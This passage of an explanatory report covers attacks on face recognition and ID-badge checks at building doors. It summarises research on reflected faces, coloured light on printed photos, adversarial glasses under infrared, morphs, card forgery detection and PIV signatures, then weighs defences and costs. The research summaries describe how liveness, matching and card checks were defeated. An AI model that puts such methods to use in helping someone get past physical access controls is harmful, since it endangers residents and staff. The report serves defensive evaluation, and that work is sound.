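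| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.04% |

At a false match rate of 5%, a random stranger should match the reflected person about 5% of the time even without a reflection, so rates of 6% to 9% are weak evidence of impersonation. The results for buffalo_l and AdaFace at the stricter setting are more convincing because they are five to seven times the expected 1%. But the researchers set the thresholds using other collections of pictures, so the true chance rate on these faces may have been different. The averages also include faint reflections, and strong ones may have worked better.

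In the paper, ArcFace accepted 33% of frames, but most of these matched a third person. Such a match wouldn't help an intruder with a stolen badge, but it could open the badgeless door. Both false match rates that Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested are far more lenient than the lobby gate's 1 in 10,000.

They attribute MagFace's resistance to the way it represents faces. The length of a MagFace embedding reflects the quality of the picture, which may help it reject a blurred mixture. But MagFace also failed to recognise 14.8% of people when there was no reflection, while none of the other four failed on more than 3.7%, so some of its resistance may come from rejecting more pictures overall.

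The liveness results are harder to interpret because the researchers used faces shown on a laptop screen, rather than living people, as the genuine faces. The next table gives the share of frames that each detector accepted as live, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Liveness detector | No reflection | Strongest reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepFace | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.8% | 79.5% |

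A face shown on a laptop is a presentation attack, so a working detector should have rejected it even without a reflection. In NIST's test, the ten best algorithms missed at most 6% of prints and screens, even when the images were zoomed in, whereas these three detectors missed at least 89%. Adding the reflection made two of them more likely to flag the face as an attack and hardly affected the third. The experiment shows that these detectors were poor at spotting screens, but it can't show whether a reflection would hide an attack from a good detector.

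Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that using living subjects would not have changed their main conclusions. That is plausible for the matchers, which process a picture of a screen much like any other picture, but doubtful for liveness detection, which is meant to distinguish a face on a screen from a living one. Two of the three detectors were also the researchers' own, trained on older public collections.

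The researchers also trained all four morph detectors themselves. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the reflected blends. Two had caught every digital morph in a comparison test but missed 20% and 51% of the reflected blends. The other two had missed 40% and 100% of the digital morphs and did better on the reflected blends. So a detector trained on digital morphs can miss reflected blends, but these weren't harder to detect in general. The reflected blends also rarely worked as morphs, because the matchers accepted fewer than 1 in 200 frames as both people.

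Fitzsimmons and Czajka give separate results for the three stages, but not the share of frames that got through all three. They used no sensor that measures depth directly. A depth reading might expose a reflected face, since there is no solid surface where the face appears to be, but this would need testing on real equipment. A guard would spot the attack more easily, because anything that casts a face into the camera's view has to be near the gate.

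### Coloured light on a printed photo

Cao and colleagues tested a full sequence of checks, which decided first whether a face was live, then whether the picture was good enough, and finally whether the face matched. They attacked it with printed portraits under coloured light. In ordinary light, only 7% of the prints passed the liveness check. With the most effective arrangement of light and camera for the attack, 96% passed it and 88% passed all three checks.

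A coloured light tints the whole picture without changing the shape of the face, so the matcher can still recognise the person. The liveness detector was trained on prints in ordinary light, and the tint made the pictures less like those examples.

The quality check made the attack harder than the liveness results alone suggest. In a simulation on 50 pictures, the researchers first searched for colours that would mislead only the liveness detector. Every picture passed that stage, but only 29% passed all three stages. When the search also accounted for picture quality, 94% passed all three. An attacker who knows about each stage can look for one change that satisfies all of them, so an owner can't estimate the combined protection by multiplying the stages' separate miss rates.

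The simulated search took roughly 20,000 attempts per picture, far more than any door system would allow, but it needed only yes-or-no answers. The results were also partly reusable. One colour got 87% of a new set of photos through the whole system with one light and camera setup, and 42% with another.

Commercial software performed much better. Cao and colleagues took 500 photos of prints under randomly chosen colours of light and tested them on liveness detectors from two companies, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. The rates were low partly because the products required a wider picture, which showed the edge of the paper. The colours weren't designed for either product, so a targeted attack might succeed more often. It is also unclear how much the colour helped, because there is no result for the same prints in ordinary light.

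Eight existing methods for making a detector more robust did little. When the test included coloured pictures, detectors using these methods rated a random real face as more genuine than a random fake only 50% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained a detector on the colours that misled it most, which raised the figure to 79%. A new search against that detector still got 77% of pictures through the whole system, down from 94%. The training also lowered the detector's score on the same measure in ordinary light, from 98% to 86%.

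Most researchers would consider coloured light on a portrait a crude attack because anyone nearby can see it. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people who said they worked in the industry, and 78% thought conspicuous attacks like this one were more harmful in practice than imperceptible noise. The sample was small and came from an online job platform, but the reasoning is sound for an unattended door, where nobody is watching and attackers are more likely to use a cheap method that anyone can learn.

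### Attacks the testers did not include

The four combined algorithms missed about 1% of all the impersonation attack pictures in NIST's test, but 10% of those showing type 4 attacks. The overall rate depends on how many pictures of each attack the testers had. Attackers choose their method, so the worst row in the table is more informative than the average.

A perfect score on one type also has a limited meaning. If a detector's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of catching all of *n* independent attacks is

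(1 − *m*)ⁿ

The best algorithm caught all 207 pictures of silicone masks. If its true miss rate were 1.4%, it would have had about a 5% chance of doing so, so its true rate on such masks is probably no higher than 1.4%. The actual limit is somewhat looser because some pictures presumably showed the same mask and so weren't fully independent. The limit also applies only to masks, cameras and lighting like those in the test. The result puts no limit on the miss rate for kinds of attack that the test didn't include.

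A new attack can be a simple variation on an old one. Cao and colleagues' detector caught 93% of their printed photos, but it caught fewer when they changed the lighting. Testers can't try every variation of every known fake, and an attacker needs only one that they missed. Ngan and colleagues describe the possible means of attack as open-ended, limited by the attacker's effort and ingenuity and by the developer's countermeasures.

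Testers can get some idea of how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks by keeping whole types of attack out of its training. In NIST's tests of morph detectors, even the best ones did far worse on morphs from unfamiliar software. The 2023 test withheld the names of most attack types for a similar reason, though developers could still have trained on them by chance. Testers still choose which attacks to include, and a real attacker may use one they left out. An owner can reasonably treat the worst published miss rate as a minimum for how often a well-informed attacker could succeed, and should ask the vendor how quickly it can update the detector when someone finds a more effective attack.

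## Checking that the badge itself is genuine

If the gate takes its reference photo from the badge, neither the matcher nor a liveness detector will stop a forger who has put their own picture on it. The operator also needs to check that the badge is genuine. Software can assess this from a picture of the badge, or a reader can check the digital signatures on a chip in the badge. Signatures are much stronger evidence, but they leave some important questions open.

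### Judging a card from a picture

A classifier scores how genuine a card looks in an image. Researchers usually test it on three kinds of fake: a printed copy, a copy shown on a screen, and a composite, in which someone has replaced the card's portrait or text. Printing leaves fine dots, photographing a screen produces wavy interference patterns, and a replaced portrait may have a visible edge. Most of this research is meant for banks and other services whose customers photograph an identity card with a phone.

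*First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Damer and colleagues, 2024) compared such classifiers on cards that the developers had not seen. Five teams submitted eight models trained on whatever data they could get. The organisers tested the models on 21,000 images of identity cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico, about a quarter of them genuine. One team's models gave every card the same score, and another team's did no better than guessing.

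*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) describes the next contest, which had two tracks. In the first, every team trained on the same 12,000 images, made from mock cards of invented people. In the second, teams could use any data, including private collections of real cards. The test cards came from the same four countries as in the previous contest.

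The last column of the table shows how many genuine cards a model rejects when its owner sets it to miss only 1% of fakes.

| Model | Equal error rate | Genuine cards rejected at 1% missed fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Best team, 2024 | 21.87% | 90.70% |
| Organisers' best model, 2024 | 4.58% | 14.96% |
| Best team, 2025, shared mock cards | 11.34% | 61.04% |
| Best team, 2025, any data | 6.36% | 23.04% |
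| Organisers' best model, 2025, any data | 6.07% | 23.64% |

The teams improved a lot in a year, but at the strict setting the best one would still stop about 461 of the 2,000 employees at the lobby gate each morning. Some of the 2025 models also took a minute or two per image. Comparisons between the years are rough, because the error rate of the organisers' own model rose from 4.58% to 6.07% even though they describe the test set as unchanged.

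The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the algorithm. The organisers trained their best 2024 model on about 268,000 private images, including 65,000 of genuine cards. When they replaced the private fakes with public ones, the equal error rate rose to 7.17%. Adding public images to the full private collection raised it to 9.02%. In 2025, the error rate of a model from the Swiss research institute Idiap similarly rose from 14.12% to 31.94% when Idiap added its own collection, mostly of cards from Switzerland and neighbouring countries, to the shared mock cards used for training.

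### Unfamiliar cards

In the 2024 contest, a model from the Chilean company IDVC had an equal error rate of 3.00% on Chilean cards, but 15.88% on Guatemalan, 18.78% on Panamanian and 30.28% on Mexican ones. Familiarity with a country's cards explains these differences better than the cards' layout does. The organisers had trained their own best model on Chilean cards but not on cards from the other three countries. When set to miss 1% of fakes, it rejected 0.5% of genuine Chilean cards and 27.3% of genuine Mexican ones. Tapia and colleagues suggest that Chilean and Panamanian cards are easier to judge because they follow an international standard for layout, but Panama was the hardest country for the organisers' model.

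Grote, Tapia and Rathgeb (2026) give a starker example in *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards*. A detector trained on one collection of mock cards flagged 2% of that collection's supposedly genuine cards as fakes, and 99% of those in another collection. The detector had clearly learned what one collection looked like, although the 99% isn't simply a mistake, because neither collection contained real identity cards. Better pictures would help only a little. Discarding the worst 15% of images, as ranked by the most useful quality measure tested, cut this detector's equal error rate by about a ninth on average.

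Developers have few real cards to learn from, because privacy law restricts who may share them. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, July 2026) surveys nine public collections and finds only one with material from real identity documents, which consists of small image patches from the cards of 30 people in Spain. The survey uses the term "Reality Gap" for the difference between such collections and actual use.

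They also tested nine publicly available models on new fakes, whose text and portraits they had altered with generative AI before printing the cards. When set to miss only 1% of the fakes, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards. At its default setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini accepted all the genuine cards but also 37% of the fakes. The test had only 136 images of genuine cards and 560 of fakes, so the 1% setting depends on five or six images. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

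An employer has an easier task than a bank, since it needs to recognise only one or two badge designs and has plenty of genuine examples. A fixed reader with its own lighting would also produce more consistent pictures than a customer's phone. Das and colleagues describe a method that adapted to a new country's cards using examples from just 50 people, with an average equal error rate of 3.10%, but the test included only prints and screens. Many company badges also have few features that are hard to copy, so a good forgery may be difficult for the classifier to detect.

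### Holograms in video

Many identity cards have a hologram over the portrait, whose colours and shapes change as the card tilts. An ordinary printed copy can't reproduce this, and a guard can check it in seconds. Software needs a video to check it, and has to separate the faint hologram from the portrait underneath.

Pouliquen, Chazalon and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents*, do this by taking the median colour of each pixel over the whole video as the still background. If *I*ₜ(*p*) is the colour of pixel *p* in frame *t*, the part that changes is

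*D*ₜ(*p*) = |*I*ₜ(*p*) − median of *I*(*p*) over all frames|

The program keeps the bright, strongly coloured parts of what remains. A classifier then checks whether each frame looks like the right hologram, and the program accepts the card if enough frames do.

Earlier methods mostly checked whether colours changed, so an imitation hologram could pass. The researchers recorded 1,200 videos of new attacks and used none for training. The table shows the share of fakes that three methods caught. The photo replacements come from an older collection.

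| Fake | Earlier hologram method | General classifier | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed copy under varied lighting | 81% | 82% | 93% |
| Imitation hologram | 2% | 52% | 61% |
| Several copies exchanged during the video | 14% | 90% | 28% |
| Portrait replaced | 92% | 70% | 59% |

No method did well on every row. The new method misses exchanged copies because it mistakes one copy for the background and the differences in the others for a hologram. The general classifier catches most of them, probably from traces of printing, so using both might work better than either. Pouliquen and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

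The last row matters most at a door, because someone who finds a genuine badge may try to replace the portrait. Part of the real hologram remains visible around the new picture, which can be enough to mislead the software. The 59% is an average over repeated tests whose results varied widely. The researchers had no new genuine videos, so it is unclear how many honest people these methods would reject in unfamiliar recordings.

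### What a digital signature adds

A digital signature doesn't depend on how the card looks. The issuer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which every reader can have. To sign the photo and card number, together called *d*, the issuer first computes a short digest *H*(*d*) and then

signature = Sign(private key, *H*(*d*))

The reader computes the digest again from the data on the card and runs

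Verify(public key, *H*(*d*), signature)

If somebody has changed even one pixel of the photo, the digest will almost certainly be different and the check will fail. A forger could sign the altered photo with another key, but the badge reader would reject that signature because it doesn't trust the key.

The signature alone doesn't reveal a copy, since a perfect copy of the data has the same valid signature. The card's chip therefore also holds its own private key, which it never releases. The reader sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with that key, and the reader checks the reply with the card's public key, which the issuer has certified. A copied card without the private key can't produce the right reply, and a recording of an earlier reply won't work because the number is different each time.

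### The checks on a US federal badge

US federal employees and contractors carry a Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card that supports all of these checks. The federal standard FIPS 201-3, NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV)*, requires the card's chip to hold a face photo, two fingerprint records, a PIN and two private authentication keys that may not leave the card.

The standard defines several ways to use the card, and a building can combine them. A door that used all of them with face recognition would make the checks below.

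| What the reader does | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the chip a random number and verifies the reply | A genuine chip is responding | Who is holding the card |
| Checks the expiry date and whether the issuer has revoked the card's certificate | The card is current and the issuer hasn't cancelled it | Whether someone has stolen it without anybody reporting it |
| Asks for the PIN | The bearer knows the PIN | Whether the holder shared it |
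| Verifies the signature on the photo and the card number signed with it | The issuer approved this photo for this card, and nobody has changed it | Whether the photo was misleading from the start |
| Compares the live face with the photo | The bearer resembles the photo | Whether the face is live, and whether the photo is a morph |

The signed photo record includes the card number to prevent a dishonest employee from combining their own signed photo with a colleague's signed card number. Without that number in the photo record, both signatures would pass even though the issuer had never put the two together. NIST requires the same card identifiers in the signed photo record and in the certificates, so the card reader can detect a mismatch.

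The reader also needs to compare the card's full number. Ferraiolo, Mehta and colleagues (2018) warn in *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* that if an access system shortens the number, it can treat two cards as the same card and open the same doors for both.

A card reader that verifies only the signed photo and the face may accept a card that the issuer has cancelled, because Ferraiolo and colleagues note that validating biometric data doesn't include a revocation check. To detect a cancelled card, the card reader has to check a certificate. If the building keeps a local list of valid cards to save time, a cancelled card continues to work until the list is next updated.

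NIST's *PIV Cardholder Authentication* rates how much confidence each check gives in the bearer's identity. Checking the chip without a PIN gives "some confidence". Comparing the face or another biometric with the signed record gives medium confidence if unattended and high confidence if an attendant is watching. An attendant can see whether the person is presenting their own face. A guard's visual check of the printed card, with no electronic check, gives "little or no confidence", and NIST now advises against relying on it alone.

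An ordinary contactless reader can check the chip's key, but a reader can access the photo only after the holder enters a PIN, usually with the card inserted. Requiring a PIN may be acceptable at a laboratory door but would cause long queues in a lobby during the morning rush.

### What a valid signature cannot show

If the issuer accepts a morph or a photo with hidden adversarial noise at enrolment, its computer signs the picture as it would sign an unaltered one. The signature even protects the misleading photo, since nobody can change it without detection.

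A signed photo is therefore only as trustworthy as the enrolment step that produced it. If an attendant took the photo, a valid signature provides that assurance at every reader. If the issuer accepted an upload without checking it, the signature shows only that the photo is the one uploaded. An issuer that discovers a morph has to revoke the card and issue another, because the old signature will still verify.

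The signature also contains no information about the person holding the card. If a thief uses an employee's card, every signature on it will be correct, so only the face comparison or the PIN can reveal the theft. Checking the chip's key doesn't prove that the card is at the door, either. Das and colleagues point out that someone can relay messages between a reader and a genuine chip somewhere else. A live face comparison would still require the person at the door to look like the cardholder.

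### Badges with only a printed photo

Many company badges have a printed photo and an electronically readable number, but no signed data. If the reader checks only the number, anyone who can copy it can make a badge that the door accepts. PIV cards once allowed this method too, but NIST removed it from the current standard.

The printed photo adds protection only if somebody can tell by looking at the card whether the photo is the original. Ferraiolo and colleagues think a visual copy of a PIV card is unlikely to survive close examination by a trained guard, because the card has security features. But they add that guards may give the card only a cursory look when people use it as a "flash pass", holding it up as they walk by. A simpler company badge has fewer security features to examine, even when the guard has time.

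A company can avoid most of this problem without buying chips by having the gate compare the live face with the reference photo in the company's own database instead of the one on the badge. Replacing the printed photo then doesn't help a forger, and it matters much less whether the badge is genuine. A forger with a copied number has no better chance of getting through than a stranger who found the real badge.

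Guards can use the same method if their screen shows the database photo. They should first compare the visitor with that photo, and can then check whether the badge has the same one. A difference might just mean that the employee has had a new photo taken, but it is a good reason to stop and ask.

A look-up costs little because the company already has the photos, and cancelling a badge takes effect as soon as someone updates the record. But if the network fails, guards may have to go back to trusting the printed photo, whereas a reader can verify a signed photo offline. A look-up also requires the gate to have access to the issuer's records, so it suits a company's own staff better than visitors from other organisations. PIV cards have to work across many federal agencies, which is one reason to put the signed data on the card.

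The database also needs protection, because anyone who can change the photo stored for employee 1147 can walk in under that identity with an ordinary badge. The company can limit who may edit photos and log every change. It could also sign each stored photo together with the employee's number, using a key that the database's administrators don't hold, so that the gate would reject a replacement. This protects the stored photo from tampering as well as signing protects a photo on a chip, but in both cases the signature doesn't help if the original photo was a morph.

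## Face readers at doors and the layers around them

Many commercial face readers already compare the live face with the operator's own record instead of the photo on a badge. In autumn 2026, the University of Kentucky was testing such readers at a handful of buildings in Lexington, including two residence halls. SmarterArticles' *Voluntary Until It Is Not* (2026) compiles the details from local news reports. The trial at the first hall, Woodland Glen IV, probably started earlier, because residents were due to get an enrolment email in January, according to the university's *Biometric Access* FAQ.

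### What the Kentucky readers store

The email comes from Alcatraz, the Californian company that makes the readers. Alcatraz says that during enrolment the user first consents, the software then turns the face into an encrypted template (presumably an embedding) and discards the picture, and the system links the template to a badge number. Under the University of Kentucky's security standard, a central access system unlocks a door after authenticating the credential presented at the reader. A recognised face therefore does the same job as a card, and staff should be able to cancel either centrally.

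The university doesn't name the model or its sensors in the FAQ. SmarterArticles calls the device the Rock, which comes in an original version and a newer outdoor version, the Rock X. The Rock X has two 8-megapixel cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Alcatraz integrates Paravision face biometrics for exterior access control*. On an older product page, Alcatraz claims it scans faces in three dimensions and works in complete darkness. A camera that works in the dark needs its own light, most likely infrared, though the company doesn't mention infrared on its current page.

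Students don't have to use their faces, since their cards and phones still open the hall. They also need the card for the front desk and their own rooms. SmarterArticles cites local news reports that, elsewhere on campus, people entering the police department and research facilities must enrol, and that the police evidence room requires both a credential and a face.

In Alcatraz's *Rock X*, its current product page, the company claims that the reader

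- recognises a person in under a second and handles up to 30 people a minute
- rejects photos, videos and masks
- flags anyone who follows an authorised person through the door
- keeps only an encrypted template, which nobody can turn back into a face.

The company publishes no error rates with these claims. Its liveness software comes from Paravision, which did well in the 2026 Homeland Security test. However, that test used phones, so a buyer would still need results for the door reader.

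The claim that templates are "one-way" is too strong. The company says it uses AES-256 encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse, so "one-way" can only describe the step from picture to template. Researchers have trained networks to reverse that step approximately, and some used this method to try to make ideal morphs. IDEMIA, another maker, calls reversing its templates "technically impossible". An operator would be wiser to guard a template and its key as carefully as a photograph.

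### Patterned glasses under infrared light

Near-infrared light is just beyond what people can see, so a reader can use it to light a face in the dark without dazzling anyone. The image changes little with the lighting in the room and has one brightness channel instead of three colour channels. Some people have assumed that infrared face recognition is safer because less variation and fewer values per pixel might leave an attacker less to exploit.

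In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) adapted the printed glasses of 2016 and tested them on face matchers that compared an infrared live image with ordinary photographs. Each matcher returned the person with the highest similarity score. The full list had 358 people from a public collection plus three volunteers, who wore the glasses. The researchers knew everything about each matcher.

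For impersonation, they searched for a pattern that

maximises α *s*(target) − β *s*(wearer) − γ *L*

where *s* is the similarity to a person's reference photo and α, β and γ set the weight of each part. The penalty *L* is the average, over everyone on the list, of

max(0, *s*(person) − *s*(target) + τ)

The method penalizes a pattern for every other person whose score comes within a margin τ of the target's. The margin matters because printing and wearing the pattern usually lowers the target's score, which must still be the highest. In tests on image files, the method succeeded in 91% of attempts against one matcher, compared with 84% when the researchers only raised the similarity to the target.

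In the physical tests, the three volunteers sat in a dark room. Each tried to dodge every matcher and, on each one, to impersonate a randomly chosen person, with ten pictures per attempt.

| Matcher | Accuracy without attack | Impersonation, image files | Dodging, worn glasses | Impersonation, worn glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 98.3% | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 99.8% | 91% | 100% | 97% |
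| LightCNN-DVG, 100 people | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 67% |
| LightCNN-DVG, 10 people | 99.9% | 99% | 100% | 77% |
| LightCNN-DVG with adversarial training | 99.6% | 53% | 97% | 37% |
| ResNeSt | 91.1% | 89% | 100% | 90% |

Infrared clearly doesn't protect a matcher from patterned glasses. The individual percentages are less reliable because each figure for worn glasses comes from 30 pictures of three people. In the 67% row, two volunteers succeeded in every picture and the third in none. As in 2016, the result depended heavily on who was impersonating whom.

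The adversarial training used rectangles pasted onto faces, the method Tong and colleagues had examined. It raised the error rate on ordinary pictures only slightly, from 0.20% to 0.44%. It cut successful impersonations to 11 of 30 pictures, but ten of those 11 came from one volunteer, who was accepted as the target every time. Dodging worked almost as well as before the training.

These matchers had no threshold, so they always picked the closest person, however poor the match. A door with a threshold might have rejected some of the pictures counted as successes in the table. Cohen and Sharif also tested worn glasses on matchers they weren't designed for. When glasses designed for one of the three main versions of LightCNN were tested on another, impersonation succeeded in 0% to 37% of pictures. It never succeeded when glasses designed for those versions were tested on ResNeSt, or the reverse.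 An intruder who doesn't know which matcher a door uses would therefore have much worse odds, though the researchers hadn't tried to make the patterns work across matchers.

Infrared can still help a liveness check. Most phone and laptop screens give off very little of it, so a face on a screen tends to look dark to an infrared camera. This difference doesn't help against glasses on a real face. As an immediate measure, Cohen and Sharif suggest having staff check that nobody is wearing anything on their face, although they consider this expensive.

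### Tests on commercial devices

Commercial devices are harder to attack than a researcher's own matcher, partly because the attacker can't inspect them. The lens, sensor noise, the camera's automatic corrections and compression also change how a pattern worn by the attacker appears in the image. *Face De-Identification* notes that these changes remove much of a pattern's effect unless its designers allowed for them.

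Leonenkova and colleagues tested patterned phone screens against a commercial camera, with 125 attempts for each method. The screens often stopped the camera from recognising enrolled users. The camera still detected a face, so a door system would probably have recorded an unknown person. The researchers didn't test any extra defences the manufacturer might offer.

That was dodging, which keeps the door shut. Among the tests on commercial products, those by Wu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues came closest to letting an outsider in, but both relied on an insider who had enrolled while wearing a pattern. They are good evidence for supervising enrolment, but provide little evidence about an outsider working alone.

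Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, used electromagnetic interference in a laboratory to distort a phone camera's pictures of faces on a laptop screen. The distortion made matchers reject up to 100% of genuine pairs. The study did not test impersonation.

### A face instead of a card, or as well as one

A door that accepts either a card or a face has two ways in. Suppose 1 in 100 would-be intruders has a working card, and a stranger has the 18% chance of matching somebody that was calculated for 2,000 enrolled people. If the two are independent, the share who could get in is

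1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.19

or 19%, compared with 1% for the card alone. With a matcher strict enough to cut the stranger's chance to 1 in 10,000, the share would be 1.01%. The optional face reader would then do almost no harm, but it still wouldn't stop anyone with a stolen card.

If the door requires both, the matcher makes one comparison, with the cardholder. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the share falls to

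0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. In Alcatraz's *Elevate Campus Security with biometrics*, the company claims that buyers can have more security and less friction at once. That is hard to achieve at a door where the card alone still works. A voluntary scheme is mainly a convenience, which may be a perfectly good reason for a university to offer it.

Requiring both a card and a face match stops someone who has only found a card and someone who only resembles an enrolled person. It doesn't stop someone who picks an enrolled person they resemble and borrows that person's card, or an outsider whose accomplice enrolled a morph or an altered photo and lends them the card.

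A hands-free reader has to compare each face with those of everyone it might admit, so the operator should keep that list short. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger has about a 3% chance of matching someone if the list covers the 300 residents of one hall, and about a 95% chance if it covers 30,000 people from the whole campus. Burt (2026) reports in *Alcatraz expands biometric access control feature set, customer base* that Alcatraz has increased its readers' capacity. The increase is useful to a large employer, but a longer list needs a stricter match threshold.

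A system can also make a one-to-one comparison without a card. Campus ID News describes an earlier reader at a women's dormitory where residents could swipe a card, key in their ID number or say their name before the face scan. Identifying the resident first avoids a search through the whole list. But a name isn't a secret, so an intruder could choose which resident to claim to be. The system was also slow, according to the report.

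### Depth sensors and stricter thresholds

A depth sensor should stop flat prints and screens, but not masks. It also can't stop patterned glasses, morphs or altered enrolment photos, because the person at the door has a real, solid face.

An operator could use the same enrolment records everywhere but set a higher threshold for sensitive rooms. This would turn away more weak impersonations, as it did with most of Kim and colleagues' generated faces. It wouldn't stop the ideal morph described earlier unless it also turned away many employees.

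### Attempt limits and logs

An intruder's chance of getting in grows with repeated attempts, just as it does when the reader compares a face with many enrolled people. If the attempts are independent, a disguise that works 16% of the time has a 41% chance of working within three attempts and a 97% chance within 20. A limit of three attempts therefore helps against unreliable disguises, but not against an enrolled morph, which usually works the first time.

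It's unclear what counts as an attempt at a hands-free reader. At ten pictures a second, a camera would have 20 after two seconds. Consecutive pictures look alike, so these aren't 20 independent tries, but the software should still count a person's whole approach as one attempt.

After too many failures at a one-to-one gate, the system can block the card. At a hands-free door, failed attempts aren't linked to a card, so the system can't block a particular person. It could lock the door for everybody, but a prankster could trigger that on purpose, so alerting staff is probably better.

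Logs help with investigations more than prevention. Alcatraz says its readers send every match and alert to a central dashboard but store no raw images. That protects privacy, but investigators can't tell from the reader's own records whether two people have been using one identity, and would have to compare video from the door. Discarding enrolment pictures creates a similar problem, because nobody can run a morph detector on them later.

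### People who follow others in

An intruder doesn't need to fool a face matcher if a resident holds the door. Some readers can detect this and raise an alarm, but the intruder is already inside by then, so the alarm helps only if somebody responds. A turnstile makes it harder to follow someone in. A mantrap, a small chamber between two doors, can prevent it by letting one person through at a time.

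Alcatraz recommends tailgating alerts and video for residence halls, and mantraps with two forms of authentication at each door for valuable research and data rooms. This is a vendor's advice about its own market, but the distinction is sensible. None of these measures stops an impostor the reader has accepted, because that person enters alone and in the normal way.

A staffed desk adds protection at a residence hall. In August 2025, the University of Kentucky's police chief announced new measures in response to "some things that happened last year". They include scanning in guests and alerting the front desk if a guest isn't a university resident, according to the Kentucky Kernel's *UK implements new security measures for 2025-26 school year*.

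### Staff as a fallback

At Woodland Glen IV, a student whom the reader doesn't recognise can use a card or phone. A door that requires a face match needs another fallback, such as a guard or an intercom. A fallback helps honest people with a bandage or a new beard, but it also gives a rejected impostor a second chance. In the earlier example, letting a guard recheck rejected people raised the share of impostors admitted from 5% to 18.3%.

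A guard on an intercom also needs a photo to compare the visitor with. If the system stores templates but no pictures, the guard has to get one elsewhere, such as from the card office. Otherwise the visitor only has to sound convincing. For a sensitive room, the guard could call a colleague who knows the person or go to the door. NIST also rates checks of US federal cards higher when an attendant is present.

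### Protecting the templates and the reader

A template database needs the same protection against tampering as a company's photo database. At enrolment, somebody should also compare each new user's face with a trusted photo.

Some systems also update their templates after enrolment. Biometric Update's *Alcatraz AI launching upgraded Rock with boosted biometric privacy* describes profiles that adapt to changes in weight or facial hair, so that people needn't enrol again. *Biometric Backdoors* describes an attack that gradually shifts a template towards another face, and an operator should ask the vendor of any system that updates templates how it prevents this.

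The reader is usually on the public side of the door. A thief who extracted its matcher could study it and design a white-box attack, which is one reason Cohen and Sharif tested attackers with full knowledge. Makers take precautions. Alcatraz's reader signals tampering when someone removes it from its mount, and Biometric Update reports that an optional module can keep data on the secure side of the door. IDEMIA's design includes tamper switches and encrypted links to a central server.

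The connection between the reader and the access system needs protection too. Once the reader has recognised someone, it typically sends on a badge number, and anyone who can forge that message can bypass the face check. Of the two common types of connection, OSDP can encrypt the message and the older Wiegand can't.

### A lobby and an evidence room

Whether to add a layer depends on how many people it delays and how much harm a wrong entry would do. The table compares the lobby gate with an evidence room that has 40 entries a day. The rejection rates are NIST's best and median kiosk figures from 2026. The extra check could be a PIN or a mantrap that takes 15 seconds. The staff costs assume 250 working days at $40 an hour.

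| | Lobby | Evidence room |
|---|---|---|
| Entries a day | 2,000 | 40 |
| People wrongly rejected a day, best matcher | 67 | 1 |
| People wrongly rejected a day, median matcher | 263 | 5 |
| Time taken by the extra check each day | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Yearly cost of that time | $83,000 | $1,700 |

An extra check pays for itself if

wrong entries prevented a year × loss from each > yearly cost of the delay

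If the check prevents one wrong entry every ten years, it is worth its cost in the evidence room when that entry would cause at least $17,000 of harm, and in the lobby when it would cause at least $830,000. An intruder in a lobby may still face locked offices, while one in an evidence room could ruin a criminal case.

The evidence room should therefore have a card, a one-to-one face comparison with a strict threshold, a barrier that admits one person at a time, and a guard to deal with rejections. A card and a quick face check, or a card alone, is enough for the lobby if the rooms that matter have their own locks. Kentucky's rules fit this pattern, since they require both credentials at the evidence room and allow either one at the residence halls.

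The calculation fits a residence hall less well, because a wrong entry could endanger someone. Delay can be dangerous too. SmarterArticles lists parts of the university's medical campus among the planned sites, and $40 an hour is too low a value for the delay when a doctor is stuck outside a ward.

### Evidence from working doors

Cohen and Sharif, like Leonenkova and colleagues, draw their evidence from tests with volunteers. Neither group describes a real intruder who used an adversarial pattern at a working door. Documented cases of morphed passports show that people use manipulated photographs to cross borders, but not how often anybody tries patterned glasses or altered enrolment photos at an office or a residence hall.

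A lack of reported attacks wouldn't show that face readers can resist them, because successful attacks seldom show up in logs and an operator who discovers one has little reason to publicise it. Intruders may also prefer to borrow a card or follow someone in, which takes no technical skill.

Operators could learn more by hiring testers to attack their doors and publishing the number of attempts and successes, but not the methods. Until they do, an owner can use experiments to estimate how well a particular attack might work, but not how likely anyone is to try it.
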